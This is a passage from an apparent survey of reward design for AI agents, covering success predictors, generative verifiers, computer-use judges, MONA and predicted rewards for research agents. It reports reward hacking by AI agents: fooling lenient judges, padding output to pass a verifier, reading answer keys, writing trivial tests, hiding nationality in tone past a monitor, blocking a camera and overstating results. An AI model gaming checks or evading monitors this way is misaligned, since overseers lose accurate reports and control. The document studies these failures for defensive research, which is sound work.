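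PPO normally includes a *critic*, which predicts the future reward from each state. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether critics can tell good actions from bad ones. They sampled several actions from the same state, completed the task several times from each, and checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order as the results. The critic's rankings were fairly accurate near the end of a task but close to random far from the end. By contrast, process reward models for mathematics became less reliable deeper into a solution, so developers can't assume that either early or late scores are trustworthy.

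Liu and colleagues then added a second output to the critic, which estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the task will eventually succeed. They train it on whole attempts, labelling every state with the final result, so it needs no restarts. An action earns credit for the change it brings, *p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ, plus a declining share of later changes. Before adding this credit to PPO's usual advantage, they multiply it by a reliability weight:

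$$c = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{\bar S(1-\bar S)}\right)\times\left(1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S-p)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}\right)$$

*S* is the actual result and *S̄* is the success rate in the current batch. Each factor stays between 0 and 1. The first compares the predictor with one that always forecasts the batch's success rate, and the second measures how much of the variation in results the predictions explain. If 40% of attempts succeed, the constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.24. A predictor with no average bias and a Brier score of 0.18 gets 0.25 for each factor, so its weight is about 0.06.

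The table gives success rates for an agent with 7 billion parameters.

| | Group-relative training on the outcome | Ordinary PPO | Best competing method | PPO with the success predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.6% | 80.4% | 94.5% | 97.4% |
| Science tasks (ScienceWorld) | 49.1% | 24.0% | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 66.1% | 68.7% | 79.7% | 83.8% |

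The new method improved on outcome-only training by 17 to 20 points, but other ways of assigning credit to individual steps achieved most of that gain. In a separate tool-use test with a different model, the method scored 51.8%, compared with 48.0% without the reliability weight and 36.3% for ordinary PPO. The version without the success predictor scored 43.3%, although it should be close to ordinary PPO, so other differences in the setup may explain part of the improvement over PPO.

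The reward in these experiments still included observed results from the environment. The predictions only helped distribute credit among the steps, and the weight reduced their influence when they were poor. Using a predictor this way is much safer than letting it replace the observed outcome.

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) takes a similar approach to training robots. It keeps the reward for completing the task and adds a bonus for actions that are more common in successful attempts than in failed ones. If an action in a given state has appeared three times as often in successes as in failures, the bonus is proportional to log 3, up to a limit. The ratio comes from a classifier trained to distinguish successful from failed attempts. Training one robot-control model this way took roughly half as long as with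 the completion reward alone.

They prove that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, provided that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Under that condition, one past success from a state shows that success is possible from that state again. Their real robots didn't strictly meet this condition but still learned faster. Customers are much less predictable than robot arms, and a reply that preceded one renewal may not have contributed to it.

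### Outcomes that can't be rerun

Monte Carlo labelling needs states that a developer can restore many times. Restoring a state is trivial for a mathematics problem, which is only text, and feasible for a coding agent that works in a copy of a project. But a customer remembers each reply, so a company can't test several replies from the same starting point. A trading agent can't undo its effect on a market either, and replaying recorded prices would leave out how other traders might have reacted to its orders.

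If the support company from earlier waits for the customer's real decision, it has only one continuation. At *p* = 0.5, a label based on a single result has a standard error of 0.5. Simulated customers could supply more continuations, and a judging model could estimate how each would end. But if the same model judges every continuation, adding more of them doesn't remove its bias.

Methods that learn from whole attempts don't need restarts. A company with 10,000 past conversations could label every message with the customer's later decision and train a success predictor like the one Liu and colleagues use. However, restarts make it easier to isolate the effect of an action. When a developer tries two actions from the same state, everything before them is identical, so a reliable difference in success rates must come from the actions. In an archive, the customers who received refunds may have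 been angrier to begin with, so a difference in their later decisions may not come from the refunds.

The predicted chance of renewal can also jump for reasons unrelated to the agent. If a customer mentions plans to expand next year, the agent's preceding message gets credit for news it didn't cause. With an accurate predictor, these errors in credit average out over many conversations and only slow learning. But the predictor is accurate only for the policy that produced its training conversations, and with a 90-day wait, even the newest labels come from the agent as it was three months earlier.

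## Training on the verdicts of generative verifiers

A generative verifier can score a single finished attempt, so it can supply rewards for tasks that a developer can't restart. Researchers have used verifiers' verdicts to train agents that repair software or operate computers, then checked the agents' work with tests or fixed rules.

### From reasoning to a reward

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, gave a language model mathematics problems with proposed solutions. The model writes out a check of the solution and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next word. Since a check can itself contain mistakes, the developer samples *K* checks and averages the scores:

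$$\hat r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_k)$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* is the solution and *v*ₖ is the text of the *k*th check. If 8 of 32 checks end in a confident "Yes" and the rest in a confident "No", the score is about 0.25.

In one problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying those two together. The proposed solution misses the word "each", so it counts $8 for the pair instead of $16 and concludes that Tim saves $42. An ordinary reward model, which outputs a score without writing anything first, gave this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier gave it 0.0015.

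When true labels exist, training raises the probability of "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for wrong ones. Training also requires examples of good checks. Zhang and colleagues had another model write these checks and kept those whose verdict matched the label. Many poor checks pass this filter because a random guess matches half the time. The researchers therefore also showed the model writing the checks a correct solution for comparison. The verifier never received that solution. Accuracy on school problems rose from 73% to 93.4% when the verifier chose among another model's answers.

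The support company could train a verifier in the same way to answer "Will this customer renew within 90 days?", using past renewals as labels. Good examples of reasoning would be harder to obtain, because a cancelled subscription doesn't show which message, if any, made the customer leave, whereas the error in a wrong solution can be found by comparing it with a correct one.

### Replacing the labels

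Sometimes a developer has a reference answer but no labels for the agent's attempts. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a verifier to compare each answer with the reference and takes the verifier's confidence as the reward. A developer with neither labels nor references can train a small verifier to imitate stronger models.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. People labelled only about 20 runs, which the researchers used to refine a prompt defining success. Two larger models then judged about 11,000 runs, and a 9-billion-parameter model was trained to reproduce their judgments. The rubric includes seven scores from 0 to 100, such as how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of success is, and a label for each step, chosen from nine classes.

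The last stage still needs labels, to fit a small statistical model that combines the scores into a reward. For reinforcement learning, Wan and colleagues fitted this model to about 1,000 runs labelled using the training environment's own rules. They also tried a version fitted to other labelled benchmarks. In the one setting where they compared the two, agents succeeded on 38.8% of new tasks with the first version and 36.5% with the second, so labels from the training environment may not be essential, although both versions needed labels from some source.

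### Training software agents on verdicts

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier on attempts to fix software issues, with test results as labels. The verifier reads the whole attempt and answers YES or NO without writing out a check. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of both words. A version trained on 500 attempts had an expected calibration error of 0.48, about seven times that of a version trained on 100,000.

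They then trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on several rewards. One reward started from a base of 1 if the code passed the tests, 0 if it failed, and −0.5 if the agent did not finish, and added the verifier's score, which was between 0 and 1. A passing attempt therefore never received less than a failing one. The verifier is most useful when every attempt in a group fails, because test results alone would then give them all an advantage of zero.

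The agent trained with this combined reward solved 54.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when trained on tests alone. The difference is 15 issues out of 500, but the combined reward also did better on four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. On those four, training on the verifier alone came within 1.3 points of training on tests alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on the verifier alone improved faster at first but had a weaker final result.

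A poor verifier did much more damage. Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training on the first went smoothly, but training on the second collapsed. To pick the best attempt, a verifier only has to rank a good one first, but reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the attempts. The second verifier's AUROC was 0.095 lower and its calibration error was three times as large, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the collapse.

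### Passing tests and being accepted

Shum and colleagues used tests both to label the verifier's training data and to measure the agent's success, so their results don't show whether maintainers would accept the code.

In METR's study of maintainers, the share of issues for which a model's change passed the tests was, on average across five models, 35 percentage points higher than the share for which maintainers would also have accepted the change. Adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected human changes narrowed the gap to 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

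When METR also counted every change that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so small objections to nearly finished work don't explain the gap. The maintainers had also agreed to overlook missing tests, which would normally count against a change.

A higher pass rate can also hide functional failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without doing its main job. Acceptance appeared to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test results. This is weak evidence, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best at their release.

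A developer could instead train a verifier on maintainers' decisions, but these are scarce. METR's maintainers reviewed only a few hundred changes, whereas Shum and colleagues needed more than 20,000 labelled attempts before their verifier generally made better choices when given more candidates. The tests that supply those labels are also flawed. OpenAI notes that issue descriptions, accepted code and tests often come out of long discussions between contributors and don't always match.

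### When the verdict rises and the outcome does not

Wan and colleagues trained computer-use agents on judges' verdicts and also evaluated the same runs with an independent check. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a working desktop computer, whose rules check whether the agent achieved the required result. They trained separate agents for web browsing, presentations and operating-system tasks, with the reward coming from either the rules or one of three judges, including the earlier CUAJudge and OS-Themis. The table gives averages for agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B.

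| Source of the reward | Rise in the share of runs it passed | Rise in the share the rules passed | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 25.6% |

Training on CUAJudge's verdicts produced by far the largest improvement as measured by those verdicts, but the improvement measured by the rules was only a sixth as large. CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points below that of the rules at the start of training and 17.7 points above it by the end. A developer who had checked the judge only before training would have worried about it failing good runs rather than passing bad ones. OS-Themis remained stricter than the rules throughout, and agents trained on its verdicts improved little.

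The rules also make mistakes. On another benchmark, a strong judge disagreed with the rules on 71 of about 1,000 runs, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from the judge agreed with it on 48 of them. That error rate is too low to explain CUAJudge's 25-point discrepancy, unless training made such errors much more common.

Across both models that Wan and colleagues trained, agents trained with SeekJudge beat those trained on the rules by 3.3 points on new tasks, even though the rules determined success. The agents trained on the rules did better on the training tasks, so they may have learned solutions too specific to those tasks. The standard error of the difference is 1.15 points, but it covers only variation between training runs. Each kind of work had at most 24 test tasks, so the result may not hold for a wider set.

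SeekJudge's design may have made it harder to fool. It first turns the run into a short text timeline, then picks out individual screenshots and asks questions about them. Wan and colleagues had found that a judge given many screenshots at once marked too many runs as successes, even when the decisive screenshot was always included. As they added screenshots, the share of its "success" verdicts that were correct fell from 56% to 45%. *OSReward* (2026) found a similar bias among leading models, which tended to mark failed computer-use runs as successes.

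An agent can also learn to exploit a specific weakness in a verifier. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper on assistants in changing environments, describes training an agent on a verifier that includes a language-model judge. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complicated code, which caused the judge to pass failed runs. The developers added a check on the style of the output, and the agent stopped doing this.

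The same problem arises when a developer improves an agent's prompts and leaves the model unchanged. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that reached a 100% pass rate by reading answer keys left in their environment, when their true success rate was 68%. Wahi now keeps the answer keys away from the agents and plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating.

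*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) surveys other defences. ZeroGUI runs its judge several times on each attempt and counts the attempt as a success only if every verdict is a pass. This greatly reduces false passes, though it can't remove an error that the judge makes every time. WebRL trains its reward model on the current agent's attempts, so that the model learns from the behaviour it has to judge. The survey describes robustness under long training as an unsolved problem.

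### Verifiers that inspect the work

A transcript may show that an agent clicked "Save" and reported success, but a verifier has to open the file to find out what is in it. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps verifiers to inspect results this way. They collected 516 attempts at 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed each attempt to restore the computer to the state the agent had left it in. Each model then judged the attempts both with and without tools for inspecting the results.

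The measure of accuracy was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of attempts judged successful that really were) and recall (the share of successful attempts that the judge recognised). With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 59 to 72 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75, so access to the environment can make up for a weaker model.

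The benefit varied with the task. GPT-5 mini improved from 45 to 76 on presentations but only from 66 to 67 on databases. One possible reason is that database commands and their results appear as text in the transcript, while a slide's layout does not.

Longer reasoning adds no evidence, as Lee and colleagues proved, but opening a file or running a program may reveal a fact missing from the transcript. Shi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. More rounds of tool use improved DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 on every kind of task they tested, while extended reasoning made almost no difference. GPT-5 mini did slightly worse at high reasoning effort than at medium.

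Inspection can't show whether a customer will renew, and it takes time and computing power on every rollout. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes SmartSnap, a method that uses less of both. It trains the agent to collect screenshots as proof of its work for a simple judge to examine. But the agent chooses the evidence, so it could learn to leave out screenshots that show its mistakes.

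Shi and colleagues did not train agents on their judges' verdicts. They showed that inspection makes verdicts more accurate for ordinary attempts, but an agent trained on those verdicts could learn to alter what the verifier inspects.

### Rewarding steps by an overseer's foresight

Adding a check, as the *Gaia2* developers did, works only if someone notices the trick. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a method for tricks that nobody notices. The name stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. The method addresses tricks that take several steps, in which an early action makes a later reward easier to obtain. For example, a support agent might write a misleading note in a customer's file because a verifier will read the note at the end.

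Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so it would reinforce the misleading note. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that step:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_t,a_t) = r^{I}(s_t,a_t) + r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

The first term is any immediate reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the task's prospects. The overseer, a person or a model, must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps the overseer expects to be useful.

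Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three simple settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rewarded the tests for being correct but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA-trained model's, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

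In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did not encode nationality this way, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.

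The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box. Agents trained to plan far ahead blocked the camera and pushed in a second box, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

The loan experiment also shows why the overseer must not wait for results. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy responded to it. They raise the same concern about the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues used for shopping advice. An overseer who sees the result is harder to win over with a single flattering answer but can end up rewarding a trick spread over several steps, so in this respect a prediction can be a safer reward than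 the outcome.

The main objection to MONA is that the overseer's foresight limits what the agent can learn. The Go program AlphaGo once made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would struggle to produce such a move. They reply that an overseer only has to recognise a good plan, which is easier than devising one. For harder judgements, the overseer could consult a research team or a prediction market. But traders who noticed the nationality hidden in a loan application might correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning the trick, and the overseer would then approve it.

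Because of this cost, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose tricks developers can still usually detect. The method also doesn't prevent an agent from deceiving the overseer within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that simply returned the expected answers to its own tests.

Current language models may also be poor judges of individual steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, had people label each step of computer-use runs and compared their labels with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The score was the average F1 for "yes" and "no" answers. The model scored 94 out of 100 on whether a step completed a subgoal, close to a second human annotator's 98. It scored 75 on whether the step made progress, compared with the annotator's 94, and 62 on whether the subgoal was achievable, compared with 92.

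The model saw the whole run, including what followed each step, which an overseer using MONA could not see. It became more optimistic with more reasoning, judging 9.7% of subgoals impossible with no reasoning and 5.1% at the maximum setting, while people judged 15.3% impossible. An agent rewarded by such an overseer could earn approval for continuing with a task it could not complete.

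## Training research agents on predicted results

Forecasts can serve as a research agent's reward, as well as help it choose which experiment to run. Two systems have tried this for outcomes that take very different amounts of time to observe. One predicts the score of a machine-learning program, which a developer could learn within minutes by running it. The other predicts which research ideas would attract more citations, which can't be observed until someone has done the research and other scientists have had time to cite it.

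### Predicting a program's score instead of running it

Yang and colleagues trained agents on 45 past data-science competitions from Kaggle. In each rollout, the agent has up to four turns to write a program, read what happened when it ran, and improve it. The reward is the final program's percentile on the competition's leaderboard of human entries. Each training step needs 64 rollouts, and each program can occupy a GPU for up to 20 minutes.

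The predictor is a language model of the same kind and size as the agent, so the agent can't benefit from a stronger model's knowledge. Yang and colleagues gave it instructions but no training. It reads the task description and the program, then makes eight separate checks. Seven look for reasons the program would fail, such as a missing library, a wrong column name or an excessive running time. The eighth rates the quality of the solution, and a predicted failure caps the score.

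The predictor also writes the feedback that the agent reads before its next turn. In one case, the agent had set the data location to the literal text "DATA_DIR" instead of looking up the folder's real location. The predictor identified the line that would fail and wrote the error message that Python would have produced. Its instructions are to pass a program unless it can point to a specific line that is certain to fail, so it is more likely to miss errors than to report false ones.

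### Correcting the predictions

Each anchor has both a predicted and an observed score. Yang and colleagues use these pairs to fit a *monotone map*, a function that converts each predicted score into a corrected one and never decreases as the prediction rises. They fit it with isotonic regression, which chooses the map with the smallest squared gap between corrected and observed scores. Here is an invented example with four anchors.

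| Predicted score | Observed score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The observed scores of the two middle programs were in the opposite order to their predicted scores, so the map gives both programs the average of their observed scores. In the real system, the map leaves predictions unchanged until 200 pairs are available, and the training program refits it after every 64 new pairs.

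The map can change the distances between rollouts' scores or make scores equal, which affects the advantages, but it can't reverse the predictor's ranking of two rollouts. If the four programs in the table formed one group, the third would have an advantage of +0.05 before the correction and zero after it.

The other correction gives executed groups more weight than predicted ones. Let *g*_E be the sum of the updates computed from executed groups, *g*_P the sum from predicted groups, and *m*_E and *m*_P the numbers of groups. The combined update is

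$$\hat g = \frac{\rho\, g_E + g_P}{\rho\, m_E + m_P}, \qquad \rho = 1 + \frac{\hat\eta^2}{\hat\eta^2_{\text{cal}}}$$

Here η̂² is the average squared error of the corrected predictions on recent anchors, and η̂²_cal is its value at the end of a warm-up period. An executed group therefore counts twice as much as a predicted one when the warm-up ends, and three times as much if the squared error later doubles. This weighting follows the standard rule for combining two noisy estimates, which is to weight each by the inverse of its variance.

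Yang and colleagues argue that if a task's result can't be predicted, the growing weight on executed groups, ρ, turns the method back into ordinary training. But they cap ρ at 4 to keep training stable, so with one executed group and seven predicted ones, the executed group gets at most 4/11 (36%) of the weight. The monotone map gives some further protection because it flattens predictions unrelated to the results, but it is fitted to all the tasks together, so it can't flatten the predictions for a single unpredictable task.

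### Better scores at a third of the cost

Yang and colleagues tested the trained agents by running the agents' programs on 14 competitions held out of training and on 60 tasks from another benchmark, DSBench. The table shows average leaderboard percentiles for the 9-billion-parameter agent.

| Reward during training | GPU-hours | Held-out competitions | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
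| Execution only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Prediction only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Prediction with anchors, both corrections | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

On the held-out competitions, training on predicted results alone produced about 70% of the improvement that training on executed results did. With the anchors and both corrections, the agent outperformed the one trained on executed results while using 30% as much compute. It also did slightly better than a 120-billion-parameter model without this training, which scored 20.5 and 31.7.

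An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes, shows that the anchors helped little by themselves.

| Corrections applied to the same mixture | Held-out competitions | DSBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Weighting only | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| Monotone map only | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| Both | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Simply mixing observed and predicted rewards raised the score on held-out competitions by only 0.7 points over prediction alone. The map raised the score more than the weighting did, as one would expect from the convergence theory.

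Corrected predictions beat execution, which is surprising because the theory guarantees only that the agent will approach the same optimum. The averages cover eight attempts per task but apparently only one training run per method, so part of the 2.8-point lead may be luck. A smaller agent with 4 billion parameters also did better with corrected predictions, by 1.2 points on the held-out competitions and 3.1 on DSBench. These results are good evidence that the method roughly matches execution, but weaker evidence that it is better.

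The method also worked for a simulated robot arm, where a vision model estimated progress from eight images of each rollout. The robot succeeded in 37.4% of attempts before reinforcement learning, 38.3% after training on observed success alone, 39.2% after training on the predictions alone and 41.2% after training on both.

Kaggle competitions are unusually favourable for a predictor. Their winning solutions have been public for years, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that current models' training data may include them. The predictor may therefore be drawing on records of which techniques worked in a particular competition, which it couldn't do for a new research question. The anchors' results also arrive quickly enough to correct the predictor while it is still scoring similar programs.

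### Rewarding ideas for predicted citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a model that proposes research ideas, a method they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. From 2.1 million papers, they formed 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subfield with similar dates. In each pair, one paper had at least eight more citations than the other, and the difference was at least 30% of the higher count.

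A judging model read the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasoned about them, and predicted which had more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers then tested it on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period covered by its training pairs. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper in both orders of presentation.

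| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 71.7% | 83.1% |

In each test pair, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other. This gap was larger than in many of the training pairs, and it makes the test easier than choosing between two similar ideas. The small judge also did poorly outside the fields it was trained on. On 160 pairs of biology papers, training raised its accuracy only from 53.1% to 56.3%.

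Tong and colleagues used this small judge to train the model that proposes ideas. The model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight possible follow-ups, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every pair, 28 comparisons in all, and an idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\ne i} s(o_i,o_j)$$

where *s* is 1 if idea *o*ᵢ beats idea *o*ⱼ and 0 otherwise. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are. The reward therefore can't show whether the ideas improve during training, and the researchers needed a separate test.

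In that test, the trained model and its original version each proposed an idea for the same 200 papers. Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea would receive more citations. They preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea in 81.5% of cases. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had not learned from citations, the figure was 73.0%. The figure would have been about 50% if training had made no difference, so training with this second judge produced almost three quarters of the gain. The citation data accounts for the remaining 8.5 points, or 12.5 points on papers published after the training period.

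Nobody carried out any of these ideas, so none has a citation count. The voting models also received the same question, in the same words, that the judge had received during training. If language models share a bias toward certain kinds of abstract, an agent that learned to exploit it would win more votes without having better ideas. Tong and colleagues defend the vote by showing that it picks the more cited paper in 84.4% of pairs from their main test, but those are published papers, none of which came from an agent trained against a judge. Si and colleagues' experiment gives a specific reason to doubt scores for untested proposals, because a model's ideas lost their apparent advantage once researchers carried them out.

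### Quality, topic or fashion

A paper can attract citations because it is good, because many people work on its topic, or because its approach is in fashion. The training pairs partly control for these other causes by matching papers from the same subfield, so the judge can't succeed by, for example, preferring computer science to mathematics. The judge also doesn't receive the authors' names.

A judge might still guess from an abstract that the authors belong to a well-known laboratory. To test this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers were by the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subfield. They also used 245 pairs with similar titles and abstracts, as measured by a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Training still improved the judges' accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these pairs, so they had learned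 to do more than recognise prestigious authors or broad topics.

The judges also improved at predicting other measures. The small judge picked the better-reviewed of two conference submissions 79.4% of the time, although these pairs set some of the best-rated submissions against some of the worst. It picked the paper that had received more online attention 82.6% of the time, as measured by the company Altmetric from sources such as news and social media. The review result suggests that the judge can detect some aspects of quality, and the attention result is consistent with it also detecting what is popular.

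Two papers on a similar topic can differ in how fashionable their methods are, or in whether they offer a general tool or a narrow application. In one example, the larger judge correctly ranked a paper on a training algorithm above one on generating training data, on the grounds that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer. That may be a sound way to forecast citations, but it applies to any paper about optimisation, good or bad. An agent rewarded according to such forecasts could learn to propose algorithms more often without their quality improving.

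The judge learned from papers that usually described finished work, so their abstracts could report real results. The agent writes an abstract for a study that nobody has done, so if the judge favours impressive findings, the agent can earn a higher reward by inventing them.

Citations also take time to accumulate. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it will ever receive, but they counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, less than 19 months after the earliest appeared. They acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. A judge trained on early counts would tend to discourage such work.

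### Published ideas and personal taste as rewards

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the research question behind an accepted conference paper and rewarded it if its idea matched the paper's method. This reward involved no forecasting. The papers appeared after the agent's training data ended, so it could not have memorized them.

Early versions of the judge were easy to fool. In one case, the agent wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the published abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and gave the agent full reward.

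After trying more than fifty prompts, Salimi and colleagues settled on a debate in which two copies of a language model analyse the match and respond to each other's arguments, and a third decides. On 177 examples labelled by experts, every idea the debate accepted was a true match, compared with 85% of those a single judge accepted. But the debate recognised only 30% of the true matches. They had also used the same examples to choose between designs, so the perfect precision is probably too optimistic, especially for an agent that continues to train against the debate.

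Experts then rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained model scored 3.43 for novelty and 3.38 for expected effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the original model. It scored slightly lower on feasibility. The trained model had chosen the most novel of ten ideas each time, which probably explains part of the difference. This reward may also count an idea that improves on the published one as a failure to match it.

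In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model on the preferences of each of five judges (two doctoral researchers and three language models). Each judge had rated 2,000 ideas. An agent with 8 billion parameters then learned to write ideas that one judge's reward model would score highly. Before each idea was scored, another language model rewrote it in neutral language to reduce the reward for persuasive wording. The reward also penalized weaknesses such as poor feasibility or presenting expected results as established facts.

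The two doctoral researchers each compared their own agent's ideas with GPT-4.1's in 30 pairs. One preferred the agent's idea in 19 pairs and the other in 17. Random choices would give 15 on average, so neither result is strong evidence of an improvement. In tests with one of the language-model judges, removing the general quality penalties hurt performance more than removing the personal reward model. The full version won 69 of 76 comparisons against the version without the penalties and 51 of 76 against the version without the reward model.

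The reward model trained on one doctoral researcher's ratings correctly ordered about 75% of the other researcher's pairs of ideas. Reward models trained on language models' ratings correctly ordered between 46% and 67% of the two researchers' pairs. If other researchers are similar, approval from several language models is weak evidence that a human expert would like an idea. Even expert approval wouldn't establish an idea's scientific impact, because a rating measures preference, and Gu and colleagues accept that judging impact requires carrying out the study.

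### Gains from random rewards

Even a measured improvement in real performance doesn't prove that the content of the reward caused it. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that trains an agent to predict what it will observe after each action. The closer the prediction is in meaning to the real observation, the higher the reward. Advocates of the method expect that an agent will act better in its environment if it learns to predict it better.

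The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the household game ALFWorld. The first was rewarded for matching the true next observation. The second was rewarded for matching an observation from a different moment in the training data, so its targets were usually wrong. The third was rewarded at random, as if by a coin flip. The training was otherwise the same.

| Reward | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 attempts |
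|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Random rewards produced 73% of the improvement in single attempts. A developer who compared only the first two rows would have credited the whole improvement to better prediction. When the game no longer listed the available actions, the agent trained on true observations succeeded in 9.0% of attempts, compared with 14.3% for the agent trained on random rewards.

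All three trained agents considered alternative actions more often and got stuck in loops less. The original model spent 25% of its steps repeating itself, compared with 2% after training on random rewards. The original model had a lot of room to improve, since 63% of its steps in the game failed to carry out an action. A stronger model might gain less from random rewards.

Che and colleagues studied rewards for the agent's own predictions, but the same doubt applies to rewards from an outcome predictor. In the citation study, the run with an untrained judge shows how much the citation data added, but not whether the rest of the gain came from that judge's preferences or from effects that random rewards would also have produced. Yang and colleagues didn't compare against a random reward either, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 9.6 to 16.1 came from the predictions. Their ablation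 is better evidence for the corrections, because all four versions used the same mixture of observed and predicted rewards and the score still rose from 16.8 to 21.6.

### Predicting success from the agent's own report

The agent's write-up is the easiest part of a long research project for a predictor to read. But it may be a poor guide to the agent's results, because agents can overstate their progress, as the one described in *ResearchGym* did.

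Suppose four rollouts each achieve 15% of the possible gain. The agent reports this correctly in two of them and reports 60% in the other two. Rewards based on execution would be the same for all four, so training would favor neither kind of report. If a predictor instead relied on the reported gains, the rollouts with inflated reports would get positive advantages, and training would make exaggeration more common.

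Agents may also misjudge whether their work answers the research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to investigate the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors clearly rejected both results. One recurring problem was poor judgement about what makes research publishable. Two projects are too few to show how common this problem is, though a second model failed in the same ways.

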